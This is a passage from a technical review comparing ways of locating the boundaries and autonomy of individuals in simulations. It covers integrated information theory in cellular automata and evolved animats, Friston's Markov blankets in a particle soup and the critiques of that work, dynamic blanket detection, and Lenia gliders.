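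These exceptions match the conditions that Bertschinger and colleagues had placed on their measure in 2008, that the system should not influence the environment and that the two should not act in synergy. Observation cannot distinguish the copied keeper from the tethered bit. In both worlds the system and its environment always agree and never change, so the runs are the same even though the causes are reversed.

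The effect of setting the mixer's bit depends on what the intervention holds fixed. Averaged over random environments, setting the bit has no predictable effect. If the environment's value is held fixed, as in Doubrovinski's definition, one can tell from the next state exactly which value the experimenter chose. Bertschinger and colleagues had concluded that in synergetic cases one cannot attribute causation to the system or the environment alone.

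Bourrat shows that A and Â differ in richer models. Suppose a system changes part of its environment and that part then affects the system, as when an animal digs a burrow that shelters it. Conditioning on the whole environment removes this indirect effect, even though the system caused it. The correct calculation conditions only on the parts of the environment that influence the system and that the system has not already influenced.

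Bourrat finds it surprising that Krakauer and colleagues did not use the causal measure in the 2008 paper, which some of them had worked on. The measure requires knowing which variables act on which. This is usually the hardest thing to establish in biological data, but in a cellular automaton the rule provides it.

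## Causal borders and the autonomy of evolved automata

Bourrat's causal measure requires a division between system and environment and a diagram of which variables act on which. Integrated information theory uses the same kind of diagram to find the division. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory to explain consciousness, and its central quantity, Φ (phi), is meant to measure how conscious a system is. One can use the theory's rule for drawing borders without accepting that claim, and several researchers have applied it to automata and models of living cells.

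### From perturbation to a border

The calculation starts from what every element would do in every situation, including situations that never come up in an actual run.

1. Set the system to each of its possible states, giving all of them equal weight, and record the state that follows.
2. Choose a candidate set of elements and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state.
3. Take each group of elements within the candidate set and calculate how its present state narrows down the set's previous and next states. Then replace some of the connections with random noise and see how much of that constraint disappears. The loss under the least damaging cut is the group's φ (small phi). A group needs both causes and effects within the set, so φ is the smaller of the two losses. Groups with φ above zero count as mechanisms.
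4. Cut the whole set by replacing all connections from one part of it to the rest with noise. The change in the collection of mechanisms, again under the least damaging cut, is Φ.
5. Repeat for every candidate set. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has a border. Sets that don't overlap with it can have borders of their own.

In a three-cell system small enough to work by hand, cells A and B copy each other at every step, and C also copies B.

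```
A <---> B ---> C
```

Suppose all three cells are live, and take A and B as the candidate set. Since A is live, B must have been live one step ago and will be live one step from now. Someone who didn't know A's state would give each of these a probability of one half. The theory measures the difference as the amount of probability that has to move from one state to another, multiplied by the number of cells that flip. Here half of the probability moves by one cell, so the difference is 0.5 for the cause and 0.5 for the effect, and A has φ = 0.5. B has the same value by symmetry. The pair adds no constraint beyond those of A and B separately, so it isn't a further mechanism.

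Replacing the connection from A to B with noise leaves A with no effect and B with no cause, so both mechanisms vanish. Each contributes its φ times the total distance its two probability distributions had moved, which is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so Φ = 1. In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) list the same value for a pair of copying elements.

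| Candidate set | Φ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Every cut breaks the loop |
| A, B and C | 0 | Nothing runs from C back to A or B |
| B and C | 0 | Nothing runs from C back to B |
| A and C | 0 | Neither acts on the other |

The border therefore encloses A and B and leaves out C, which only reads what the others do.

This rule avoids some of the mistakes that come from adding up the information a system carries into its future. Two copying pairs side by side carry twice as much information as one, but the four cells together have Φ = 0, because a cut between the pairs changes nothing. In the sliding row of rule 240, any window smaller than the whole circle also has Φ = 0, because within the window the front end does not act on the back end. The bit that never changes, which scored highest on both the organismal and the colonial measure of individuality, gets no border, because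 in this version of the theory an element that acts only on itself does not form an integrated whole.

### Rings of cells

Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, ran the procedure on elementary cellular automata whose cells form a ring. The 256 rules reduce to 88 classes if rules that differ only by mirroring left and right, swapping live and dead, or both count as the same. They calculated Φ for all 88 on rings of five and six cells.

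The worked example is a six-cell ring under rule 232, where each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. Three adjacent cells are live and the other three are dead. Of the 63 possible groups of cells, 14 are mechanisms. The least damaging cut removes the live half's influence on the dead half and gives Φ = 0.83. No smaller set scores higher, so the border encloses the entire ring, although a person would probably see a live block against a dead background.

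Across the 88 classes, Φ was related to the kind of pattern a rule produces:

- Rules that quickly lead to a uniform row have zero or low Φ.
- Rules with random-looking patterns have the highest values.
- Rules that mix order and disorder, such as rule 106, have intermediate to high values and mechanisms of every size.
- Rules that settle into stable or repeating patterns vary a lot, and some score as high as the random-looking ones.

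Under rule 90, the rule in the example of the pupils and their hats, single cells are not mechanisms, but pairs of cells separated by one cell are. Φ on five-cell rings correlated with how long 15-cell rings could run before repeating themselves (rank correlation 0.53), and Φ on six-cell rings correlated with the same measure on 14-cell rings (0.59).

Φ is hard to use for finding objects because it measures what the cells could do. A five-cell ring under rule 106 has all 31 possible mechanisms even when every cell is dead. Albantakis and Tononi accept this and argue that an inactive system can still have a rich causal structure. But someone looking for a glider needs a method that treats it differently from the empty cells around it, and in an automaton those cells follow the same rule and have the same connections as the glider's cells. Their rings had at most seven cells, so the study could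 not show whether a border would ever form around a moving pattern.

### Creatures that catch blocks

The same article also covers non-uniform systems. Its simulated creatures first appeared in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments*, published in 2014. Each has two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, and has to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Mutation and selection over 60,000 generations determined the connections and each element's rule. Each of the four tasks had 50 independent runs, and the harder tasks required more memory.

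Creatures with Φ = 0 could reach a perfect score in the two easier tasks, but only creatures with integrated networks (Φ > 0) did well in the harder ones. Albantakis and Tononi explain this by the limit on hidden elements, since a network with loops can have more mechanisms with the same number of elements. Among all the perfect scorers that evolved in the first task, those with Φ > 0 used 332 different behavioural strategies, while those with Φ = 0 used 44. However, among the final creatures of the hardest task, the correlation between Φ and success was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

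### Eight proteins in a yeast cell

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) looked for causal borders in an existing model of how fission yeast divides. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent. A protein's next state depends on whether the proteins acting on it mostly activate or mostly inhibit it. Of the model's 512 states, 378 lead to one fixed state, which represents the end of the cell's division cycle.

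One protein, SK, sends signals to the others but receives none, so it cannot belong to any integrated set. Marshall and colleagues analysed the other eight in the fixed state and found that 49 of their 255 possible groups are mechanisms. Only five sets of proteins have Φ above zero, and three of these are local peaks: all eight proteins at 0.431, a set of six at 0.001, and a set of three at 0.090. The set of three is part of the set of six, and both are part of the full eight. Overlapping sets can't each have a border, so only the set of all eight, which has the highest Φ, keeps one.

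The three proteins in the set are the ones that most affect how many starting states lead to the end of the cycle. As a mechanism, they push the network's four control points, two of which are in the set, towards the values that guarantee that ending. An experimenter can use the four control points to steer the model from outside, but these four points do not form a mechanism together.

Marshall and colleagues also found that the eight proteins stay integrated through every phase of the cycle, while a stripped-down version of the network, with only the connections needed to reproduce the cycle, does not stay integrated throughout. They take a stable border as a sign of autonomy, but they looked for it only among nine proteins that earlier modellers had chosen. The model has no membrane and includes only a small fraction of a yeast cell's interactions, so the analysis can't show whether the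 border would match the cell's own.

### Ninety-seven networks that follow a path

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares a wide range of autonomy measures on evolved creatures. Each creature has a network of two-state units, with four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motors. The environment sets the sensors, and the motors move the creature but don't feed back into the network. The experimenter specified all of these units, so each creature's border was given from the start. The study offers no evidence that any of the measures could detect a creature whose border hadn't been specified.

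Each creature must follow a path on a grid. Its sensors register whether it is on the path, off it or at a turn, and detect a sign that indicates left or right. It gains a point for each path location it visits and loses a quarter of a point for each step off the path. If it reaches the goal early, it gets the remaining time as a bonus. The signs differ across the three conditions.

| Condition | Signs | Generations | Final creatures that completed every path |
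|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signs | Two, always with the same meaning | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Two random signs | Two, with meanings assigned anew in each trial | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
| Four random signs | Four, with meanings assigned anew in each trial | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

In the random conditions, a creature does best if it works out what a sign means and remembers it for the rest of the trial. Albantakis took one creature from the last generation of each of the 150 runs and analysed the 97 that had completed every path. All 97 also completed two new paths.

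Fixed-sign networks used 1.9 hidden units on average, while the others used 3.4. Albantakis distinguished networks with loops between hidden units from feed-forward networks, where influence between units runs in only one direction. All 97 networks had at least one hidden unit that acts on itself, which is enough to store a bit. Most fixed-sign networks were otherwise feed-forward, but looped and feed-forward networks both evolved in every condition.

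The measures fall into four families. Structural measures describe the wiring. Informational measures, which include Krakauer and colleagues' A, A* and nC, use the activity recorded while the creature performs the task. Causal measures are calculated by intervening to set the network to each of its states. Dynamical measures describe how varied the activity is and how long the network takes to settle when its inputs are held constant.

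| Measure | Between conditions | Between networks within a condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, given four steps of sensor input | About 0 bits with fixed signs, about 1 bit with random signs | Hardly varies |
| A* | Differs between all three | Highest values in networks with loops |
| Causal version of A | Higher with random signs | Varies widely |
| Φ of the best set of hidden units | Highest on average with two random signs | Zero for every feed-forward network |
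| Share of hidden units in causing actions | No clear ordering | Varies widely |

The observed version of A therefore reflects the task. The one bit measured in the random conditions is probably the remembered meaning of the sign. Since that memory came from the environment, Albantakis expects the bit to disappear if the calculation covers more of the past. She objects to a definition of autonomy that discounts memory altogether, because memory lets a creature respond to more than its immediate surroundings.

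A correlated closely with A* (0.85) and with its own causal version (0.70), as did A* with its counterpart under intervention (0.78). But because the networks are deterministic, A* was almost the same as the entropy of the network's activity (0.99). The summed φ of all mechanisms correlated with the size of the largest looped group of hidden units (0.80). Measures of informational closure such as nC differed little between conditions and had no clear relation to Φ, although these measures and Φ are both supposed to capture how far a system is closed off from its environment.

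One measure of the variety of a network's activity gave opposite rankings of the conditions for recorded activity and for activity after intervention. Albantakis concludes that the environment accounts for almost all of the complexity in the fixed-sign networks, whereas the other networks could do more than the task required.

One measure of autonomy is the share of responsibility for a network's actions that belongs to its hidden units rather than its sensors, calculated by tracing each motor state to its causes one step earlier. This share did not correlate with any other autonomy measure. One fixed-sign network had a high share but a low score on the causal version of A, with Φ = 0. Another had a low share and an intermediate causal A. Albantakis treats self-determination, closure and agency as separate aspects of autonomy, so a network can have a lot of one and little of another.

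The 97 networks were equally successful but did not necessarily behave the same way. Creatures in the random conditions could succeed with slower strategies that did not involve learning the signs, and two in the four-sign condition had no working sensor for the signs. Some of the variation within a condition may therefore come from different strategies.

The comparison also shows that the border rule, applied without restriction, would never include a sensor or a motor in the highest-scoring set, because only hidden units can belong to loops. A motor, like cell C in the three-cell example, only receives input. The border would run inside the creature and leave out the parts with which it perceives and acts. A feed-forward creature that completes every path would have no border.

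### Disagreement, ties and the choice of units

Φ is one of several proposed measures of integrated information. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring integrated information*, compared six of them on simulated networks of eight nodes, whose next values were weighted sums of current values plus random noise. No two measures agreed consistently across the analyses, and only some appeared to reflect the combination of specialised parts and overall coordination that such measures are meant to capture. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring set could therefore draw different borders depending on the measure.

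Even a single measure can leave the border undecided. Hanson and Walker consider two cells that are both currently dead and each read both cells. The first becomes live if both are live, and the second if at least one is. One can describe the cause of the first cell's current state as a constraint on its own past state, on the other cell's or on both, and φ is 1/6 in each case. The theory requires the cause with the highest φ but has no agreed way to break a tie. The choice doesn't change φ, but it does change Φ, which also depends on the shapes of the probability distributions. Following every branch gives 83 possible values of Φ, including zero, but the standard software reports only one of them, 0.09.

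Hanson and Walker calculated the possible values for ten published systems. Only the copying pair had a single value, and the range for three of the ten included zero, which leaves open whether those systems have a border at all. One of the three is the set of three yeast proteins, from a study Walker co-authored. Its published value is 0.09, but 244 values are possible, from 0 to 0.83, and the highest exceeds the published value for the full set of eight proteins. The full set presumably has a range too, but the computation is too large to carry out.

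They also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but that argument appears to contain a mistake. They count at most n² ways to distribute n units of probability over n states, when the limit is nⁿ. With that correction, their comparison no longer guarantees ties in large systems, and how often ties occur there is still unknown.

The result also depends on the choice of units. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018) treats groups of elements as single units. In its example, the original logic gates gave Φ = 0.453, units averaging 2.75 gates gave 0.080, and units averaging 11 gates gave 2.333. Most other groupings gave zero. If a coarser description can score higher, a search of a cellular automaton has to cover ways of grouping cells into larger units as well as sets of cells, even though cells seem to be the natural units.

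That adds more computation to an already demanding search. A system of n two-state cells has 2ⁿ states and 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets, and for each set the search must test every group inside it under every cut. Albantakis and Tononi used only six or seven representative states per rule, even on rings of five or six cells. A glider with the dead cells that Beer includes has 22 cells and about 4.2 million states, not counting any surroundings.

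### Whether structure should count if behaviour is the same

Albantakis describes two creatures from the condition with two random signs, both of which completed every path. In one, all four hidden units form a loop, while in the other, influence between the hidden units runs one way, so Φ is zero. She argues that autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy.

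Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued the opposite about consciousness in *The unfolding argument* (2019). A network with loops can be unfolded into a larger feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Φ drops to zero but the behaviour stays the same, so they argue that no experiment relying on behaviour or reports could confirm that Φ matters.

The objection is weaker for simulated worlds, where a researcher can inspect every connection, but it still leaves open why loops should be the criterion. The comparison of 97 networks can't answer that, because Φ is zero for feed-forward networks by definition and so was bound to separate them from the rest. The block-catching creatures give some independent support, because loops helped them when hidden elements were scarce. But feed-forward networks completed the path task in all three conditions. The yeast model is a cleaner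 case of matched behaviour than the creatures, because the full and the stripped-down network go through exactly the same cycle. But the two networks differ in how many other starting states lead to the end of that cycle, so the extra structure would still affect behaviour if someone disturbed the system.

Albantakis's best argument for looking at structure is that it can help determine how many individuals there are. Two independent modules can score about the same on informational closure or dynamical complexity as one unified system, but a cut between the modules makes no causal difference, so Φ for the pair is zero. A researcher could accept this as a reason to use causal structure to count individuals, and still judge each one's autonomy by its behaviour.

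## Markov blankets in particle simulations

A Markov blanket can be found from a record of which parts of a system act directly on which others. This is much less information than the border rule of integrated information theory needs. That rule requires the effect of every possible state of the system, which limits it to systems with a handful of units.

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is a second set that screens it off from the rest of the network, which means that anyone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the first set from the other variables. In a network of this kind, the blanket consists of the set's parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and the other parents of its children. The example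 of the pupils' hats shows why the other parents belong. Knowing one neighbour's hat doesn't help someone work out the other's, unless they also know which hat the pupil between them wears next, in which case they can work it out exactly.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that a Markov blanket separates a living thing from its world. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argued that something lifelike will almost inevitably appear wherever many parts interact only at short range, and he looked for it in a simulation.

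### A soup of 128 particles

Each of the 128 particles in Friston's soup stands for something like a large molecule. It has a position, a velocity and three numbers for its electrochemical state, which follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Particles less than one unit apart affect one another's electrochemical states. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly if their third electrochemical numbers agree. Friction slows them, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. A random third of the particles, which Friston calls closed, cannot influence the electrochemical states of others.

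He then searched the soup as follows.

1. Run the simulation for 2,048 seconds. In a matrix A, put a 1 in row j and column i if particle i could influence particle j at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. Combine children, parents and other parents of children into the blanket matrix.

```
B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA
```

3. Calculate the leading eigenvector of B. It gives each particle a score, which is high if the particle is linked to many others with high scores.
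4. Call the eight particles with the highest scores internal.
5. Call every other particle that B links to an internal one part of the blanket, and all the rest external.
6. Call a blanket particle sensory if external particles influence it, and active if they do not.

The search placed 38 particles in the blanket and left 82 outside. The internal particles sat close together with the blanket around them. The active particles lay beneath the sensory ones, and Friston compares this arrangement to a cell's internal skeleton supporting the receptors in its membrane.

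A row of seven identical elements, each acting only on its immediate neighbours, gives a similar picture. Suppose we ask for one internal element.

```
element    1      2      3      4      5      6      7
score     0.38   0.71   0.92   1.00   0.92   0.71   0.38
label     ext.   sens.  act.   int.   act.   sens.  ext.
```

Elements 3 and 5 are in the blanket because they influence element 4 directly, and elements 2 and 6 are in it because each shares a child with element 4. The middle of this row differs from the rest only in its distance from the ends, yet the procedure finds a core, an active layer and a sensory layer. The layers in the soup may therefore reflect short-range contact more than any organisation of the particles.

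Friston fixed the number of internal particles, the length of the window and the range of interaction in advance, and looked for only one cluster. He also chose an example in which the soup settled down, although he says it did so for most parameter values. Closed particles ended up at the edge, and none was internal in any of his simulations. The scoring makes that result more likely, because a closed particle has no children and so has fewer links in B.

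### What the internal particles were said to infer

Friston's larger claim is that the inside of a blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside. His argument assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed probability, so one long run can stand in for many separate runs. He associates each internal state with a probability distribution over external states, as if it encoded a belief, and defines a quantity called free energy.

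```
free energy = −ln p(sensory, active, internal)
              + mismatch between the belief and the actual
                distribution of external states, given the rest
```

The first term is large when the blanket and the inside are in an unusual state. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. According to Friston's free energy lemma, internal and active states move as if they were reducing this sum. If so, the system would appear both to keep itself in its usual states and to form accurate beliefs about its surroundings.

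To test this in the soup, he summarised the electrochemical activity of the eight internal particles over the last 512 seconds and used the summary to predict the motion of each external particle. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external motion reversed in time. The summary predicted the motion of five of the 82 external particles better than that of any particle in the reversed data. The best-predicted particle was the furthest from the internal particles.

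Friston gives the probability of such a result by chance as 0.00052, which appears to be the binomial probability of six or more successes. The probability of five or more is 0.0034. That is still small, but both figures treat the 82 particles as independent, and the particles constantly interact. The test does support some statistical link between inside and outside, but calling that link inference takes a further step. Friston compares it to Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny movements of the beam that held them, and by the same test each clock would be inferring the other.

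In his last experiment, Friston made the sensory, active or internal particles closed and ran the soup for another 512 seconds. The cluster fell apart in each case, while an undisturbed one kept its shape, and he took this as evidence of self-maintenance. But the attraction between particles depends on their electrochemical states agreeing, so cutting the links that synchronise them should loosen any cluster. He lesioned only these three groups, so we don't know whether a clump elsewhere in the soup would also have fallen apart.

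### Two definitions that come apart

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that work on the principle had used two definitions of a Markov blanket as if they were equivalent. Under the first, internal and external states do not act on each other directly. Under the second, internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket's state at the same moment. They constructed some small systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second.

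A boundary can be a Markov blanket by its wiring but not by its probabilities. Suppose an outside bit E almost never changes. A boundary bit B takes a new reading of E at every step and is right 90 percent of the time, and an inside bit M stores B's previous reading. E and M never interact directly. If B currently reads 1, E is 1 with a probability of 90 percent. If M is also 1, this rises to 99 percent, and if M is 0, it falls to 50 percent. M therefore provides information about E that B's present state does not, so E and M are not conditionally independent given B. Friston's matrix records only wiring, so his search did not establish that his 38 particles make the inside and outside conditionally independent.

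Biehl and colleagues also disprove the free energy lemma as Friston stated it in 2013. Some systems satisfy both definitions but have no suitable belief that depends only on the internal state. Where such a belief does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the actual distribution. Friston concluded that the mismatch is zero because its gradients are zero, but zero gradients only mean that the mismatch doesn't change as the internal and active states vary. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the argument can be repaired.

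Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accept in their reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, that neither definition implies the other. They say that the principle applies only where both hold and the coupling is sparse, so that no state is influenced by all the others, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They derive a form of dynamics that meets these conditions and note that the counterexamples do not have it. They also replace the internal state in the lemma with the average internal state for a given blanket state.

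This repair has a problem, which the critique had already pointed out. The average depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why we should say the inside holds the beliefs. If the probability definition is satisfied, the inside has no information about the outside that the blanket lacks.

The reply also includes, as a special case, a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states that interact only with their neighbours, and suggests that such chains may be ubiquitous where interactions are short-range. The row of seven elements is one, but Biehl and colleagues doubt that the labels mean much there, because the "sensory" elements do not act on the inside and the "active" ones do not act on the outside.

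Researchers also disagree about how many systems have Markov blankets. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera and colleagues, 2022) reports that systems meeting all the conditions are extremely specialised and generally lack the asymmetric couplings expected between an organism and its world. *On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead and colleagues, 2023) argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets, citing proofs that in a broad class of systems the probability of finding an approximate blanket approaches 1 as the system grows. Either answer makes blankets unhelpful for finding individuals, because most organisms would lack one or nearly everything else would have one too.

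### A modelling tool or a real border

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues question the inference from statistical Markov blankets to boundaries between agent and environment. In a summary post with the same title, Baltieri (2021), one of the four authors, says that Pearl's blankets are tools for reasoning with a model, whereas work on the free energy principle uses them, apparently literally, as that boundary.

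In Friston's soup, the blanket could have been different if he had asked for 20 internal particles, or had counted contacts over 10 seconds instead of 256, even though every particle would have moved exactly as before. This is harmless if the blanket is a tool, but a physical boundary such as a cell's membrane does not change with the settings of an analysis.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), the loose definition hides the difference between observing and intervening. An organism has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause, so the commentary places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". In a simulated world, the bigger problem is that blankets are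 too easy to find. At any given step, a single cell in the Game of Life has a blanket of 42 cells, made up of nine at the previous step, nine at the next step and 24 others at the same step. This is true whether the cell is part of a glider or of empty space.

### Causal blankets

The bit M above is a simple memory, and the probability definition excludes it. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, object that this rules out ordinary features of cognition, such as an old memory that no present sensation causes and no present action expresses. Their alternative compares past with future. A researcher first divides the world into two parts, X and Y, and then

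- groups together all pasts of X that give the same predictions of Y's next state, whatever Y's own past; the group that X is in is the active variable;
- does the same with X and Y exchanged, which gives the sensory variable.

The sensory and active variables together form the causal blanket. The grouping follows the same principle as local causal states and generalises Biehl and Polani's method of sorting surroundings into perceptions. It doesn't require the system to be memoryless or its probability distribution to have settled. In the three-bit example, with E as one part and B and M as the other, the sensory variable is E's value. The active variable has only one value, because neither B nor M affects E.

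Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, so the blanket can't show which division is right. To measure how well a perception–action loop describes the system, they propose the mutual information between the two parts' next states, given both pasts. If a shared coin toss sets both parts at every step, this quantity is 1 bit, because no blanket between the parts captures the reason they agree. One version of integrated information is the sum of this quantity and the information transferred each way across the blanket.

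This measure cannot choose between candidates in a deterministic automaton. The two pasts together determine both next states, so the mutual information between a candidate and the rest of the grid is zero, whether the candidate is a whole glider or half of one. The division also assigns a fixed set of cells to each part, so a glider would soon leave its cells.

### Letting the labels move

Friston assigned labels to particles, so an internal particle could move and remain internal. But a particle would also keep its label if it entered or left the cluster. He wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because its molecules are replaced almost instantly. Critics later used flames and organisms as counterexamples to the whole approach.

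In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) let labels change over time. Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements and assumes that three hidden sets of numbers summarise them: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside of the object.

```
next (s, b, z)   = linear function of (s, b, z) + noise,
                   with no direct terms between s and z
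element i's data = linear function of s, b or z, depending on
                   i's current label, + noise
i's next label   = random draw from a table of transitions,
                   with none directly between inside and environment
```

An element that leaves an object must pass through the boundary. Each label can have several "roles", so elements with the same label can behave differently. The algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden numbers from the current labels and relabelling the elements to fit those numbers, refitting the model as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem, with 50 passes through the data, and kept the run with the best score. The score is higher for a better fit and lower for a more complex model.

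The penalty largely determines which object is chosen. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that blankets alone admit far too many candidates and moving blankets admit vastly more. They therefore prefer the labels that give the simplest account of the whole system. Biehl's low-scoring groupings are similar in that they give the shortest part-by-part description of a history.

The dynamic algorithm was tested on four simulated systems. The simplest is Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The dynamic algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls on either side as the object and the resting balls as the environment. It labelled balls as boundary only briefly around each collision, so the boundary was empty most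 of the time. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Viewers do see the cradle in both ways, but the two solutions give different objects.

The burning fuse directly tested the flame objection. The data were fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse in 200 simulated burns. The best-scoring solution labelled the flame as the object, its leading and trailing edges as the boundary, and both burned and unburned fuse as environment. When a flame went out, its label disappeared. Some lower-scoring runs instead labelled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object. The object's hidden variables followed the heat released, while the environment's followed the flame's position. If internal states are supposed to encode the outside world, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

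In the Lorenz system, the algorithm had only one moving point to label. It labeled the point "object" near one of the two lobes of its path, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between. The labels therefore divide up time, and there is no surface separating an object from its environment.

The last test used Particle Lenia, a version of Lenia built from particles that attract and repel one another. A random soup of particles gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating, whip-like arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects and set the model to favour compact ones. The model used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles circling between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

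This test comes closest to finding a creature. The algorithm found parts that a viewer would name, without being given their locations. But it did not identify the whole cell as an object, and it labelled the membrane as a different object once the membrane grew arms. The labels mark kinds of behaviour, so a researcher following one individual through its development would still have to decide that the two membranes are the same one.

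Beck and Ramstead say the algorithm is unreliable for prediction. Its linear equations treat any nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data the probabilities of its labels drift towards being equal everywhere. Their general theory lets the boundary's state influence how labels change, but the version they tested does not.

### Stones, flames and organisms

Markov blankets are not unique to living things, and the static kind does not even require an object with a surface. In 2013, Friston asked whether lifelike behaviour is everywhere if blankets are everywhere. He conjectured that the blankets of organisms have unusually low entropy, meaning that they vary little. A petrified stone also has low entropy, so he added that an organism must move through many states while returning to a limited set of them. He did not define a measure for this or apply the idea to the soup.

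Later work by supporters makes narrower claims. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* treats a blanket as necessary for life, which leaves open that lifeless things have them too. *The Markov blankets of life* distinguishes mere active inference, which the free energy principle ascribes to anything with a blanket, from adaptive active inference, and argues that only the latter makes a system autonomous.

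Beck and Ramstead make no claim about life, and say that their labels are useful for prediction and compression but have no metaphysical significance. They count two objects as the same type if swapping their insides would not change the statistics of how the boundary behaves over time in a given environment. A living cell and a machine that reproduced everything the cell's membrane does would therefore be the same type of object. In integrated information theory, by contrast, Φ can differ between two systems that behave identically.

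## Moving creatures in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous automaton whose creatures are soft-edged blobs. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labelled the parts of a cell-like creature in a variant called Particle Lenia. Beer listed all the surroundings a glider can meet, but a Lenia blob can meet far too many to list. Researchers mostly study these creatures without deciding which cells belong to one. They run a simulation, check whether something localised is still there at the end, and then disturb it to see what happens.

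### A rule with soft edges

Chan (2018) built Lenia as a continuous version of the Game of Life. A cell's state can be any number from 0 to 1, and its neighbourhood is a disk, usually with a radius of a dozen or more cells. Each update has three parts.

```
potential  = weighted average of the states in the disk
growth     = 2 × exp( −(potential − μ)² / (2σ²) ) − 1
next state = state + Δt × growth, clipped to between 0 and 1
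```

The weights make up the kernel and form one or more rings. In the simplest kernel, the weight is greatest for cells halfway between the centre and the edge of the disk, and zero at the centre and the edge.

Chan's standard example is Orbium, a disk-shaped glider, with μ = 0.15, σ = 0.016 and Δt = 0.1. With these settings, a cell grows if its potential is between 0.131 and 0.169 and decays otherwise. A fully live cell in a neighbourhood that stays much too crowded or much too empty fades to zero in ten steps, whereas a Game of Life cell would die in one. Empty space stays empty because clipping stops states from falling below zero.

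According to *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2024), moving creatures in Lenia destroy matter behind them and recreate it in front, so they don't carry it along with them.

### Four hundred species, sorted by eye

Chan identified more than 400 species in 18 families, many by a kind of selective breeding. He started from random patches or a known creature, then changed the rule's settings or edited the pattern by hand. He kept patterns that survived, stayed stable, looked appealing or were new. He also let a program explore the settings, but found this ineffective without some form of pattern recognition.

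Chan supplemented visual inspection with summary statistics, such as a creature's total mass (the sum of its cells' states), its centre of mass, its speed, and the difference in mass between its left and right sides. He collected more than 1.2 billion such measurements, which helped to separate similar species in a genus he named Paraptera. For example, one species jumps, so its total mass fluctuates strongly while its two sides stay balanced, whereas another walks, so its mass shifts from side to side.

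The statistics cover the whole grid, so they describe a creature only if it is alone. With two creatures, the centre of mass lies somewhere between them. Chan made Orbium collide and saw them bounce apart, fuse, travel on in parallel, explode or destroy each other. Sometimes only one survived, and the statistics don't identify which one.

Species are also hard to define. Chan counts two creatures as the same species if he can turn one smoothly into the other by adjusting the settings. But some creatures switch spontaneously among several shapes, each resembling a different species. He leaves open whether anyone can classify Lenia's creatures objectively.

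### Creatures that need a coarse simulation

Chan also asked whether ideal creatures exist in a perfectly continuous Lenia, which a computer can only approximate. When he shortened Orbium's time step from 1/4 to 1/2560, measurements of the creature approached limiting values. This suggests that a "true Orbium" exists, which the simulations approximate.

Some gliders can fall apart at one resolution and become stable again at a coarser one. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024) reports this for three of five gliders, tested under four sets of rules. For two of the three, storing the cell states less precisely could also restore stability. The paper calls such gliders "non-Platonic", since they don't seem to approximate an ideal pattern. The other two, including Orbium, did behave like approximations of one.

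One possible cause is the clipping. Asymptotic Lenia, a later version, removes it by letting each cell relax towards a target value that depends on its potential. In *Continuous Game of Life*, Guillet and Jülicher (2026) review this work and write that ordinary Lenia's gliders tend to vanish as the time step shrinks to zero, while asymptotic Lenia still has gliders in that limit, with different shapes. Earlier work had suggested that asymptotic gliders probably avoid this problem, but *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (2024) presents one that does not.

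Removing the clipping also makes it possible to define a glider by an equation. If A is the pattern of states, asymptotic Lenia's rule is

```
rate of change of A = target(potential) − A
```

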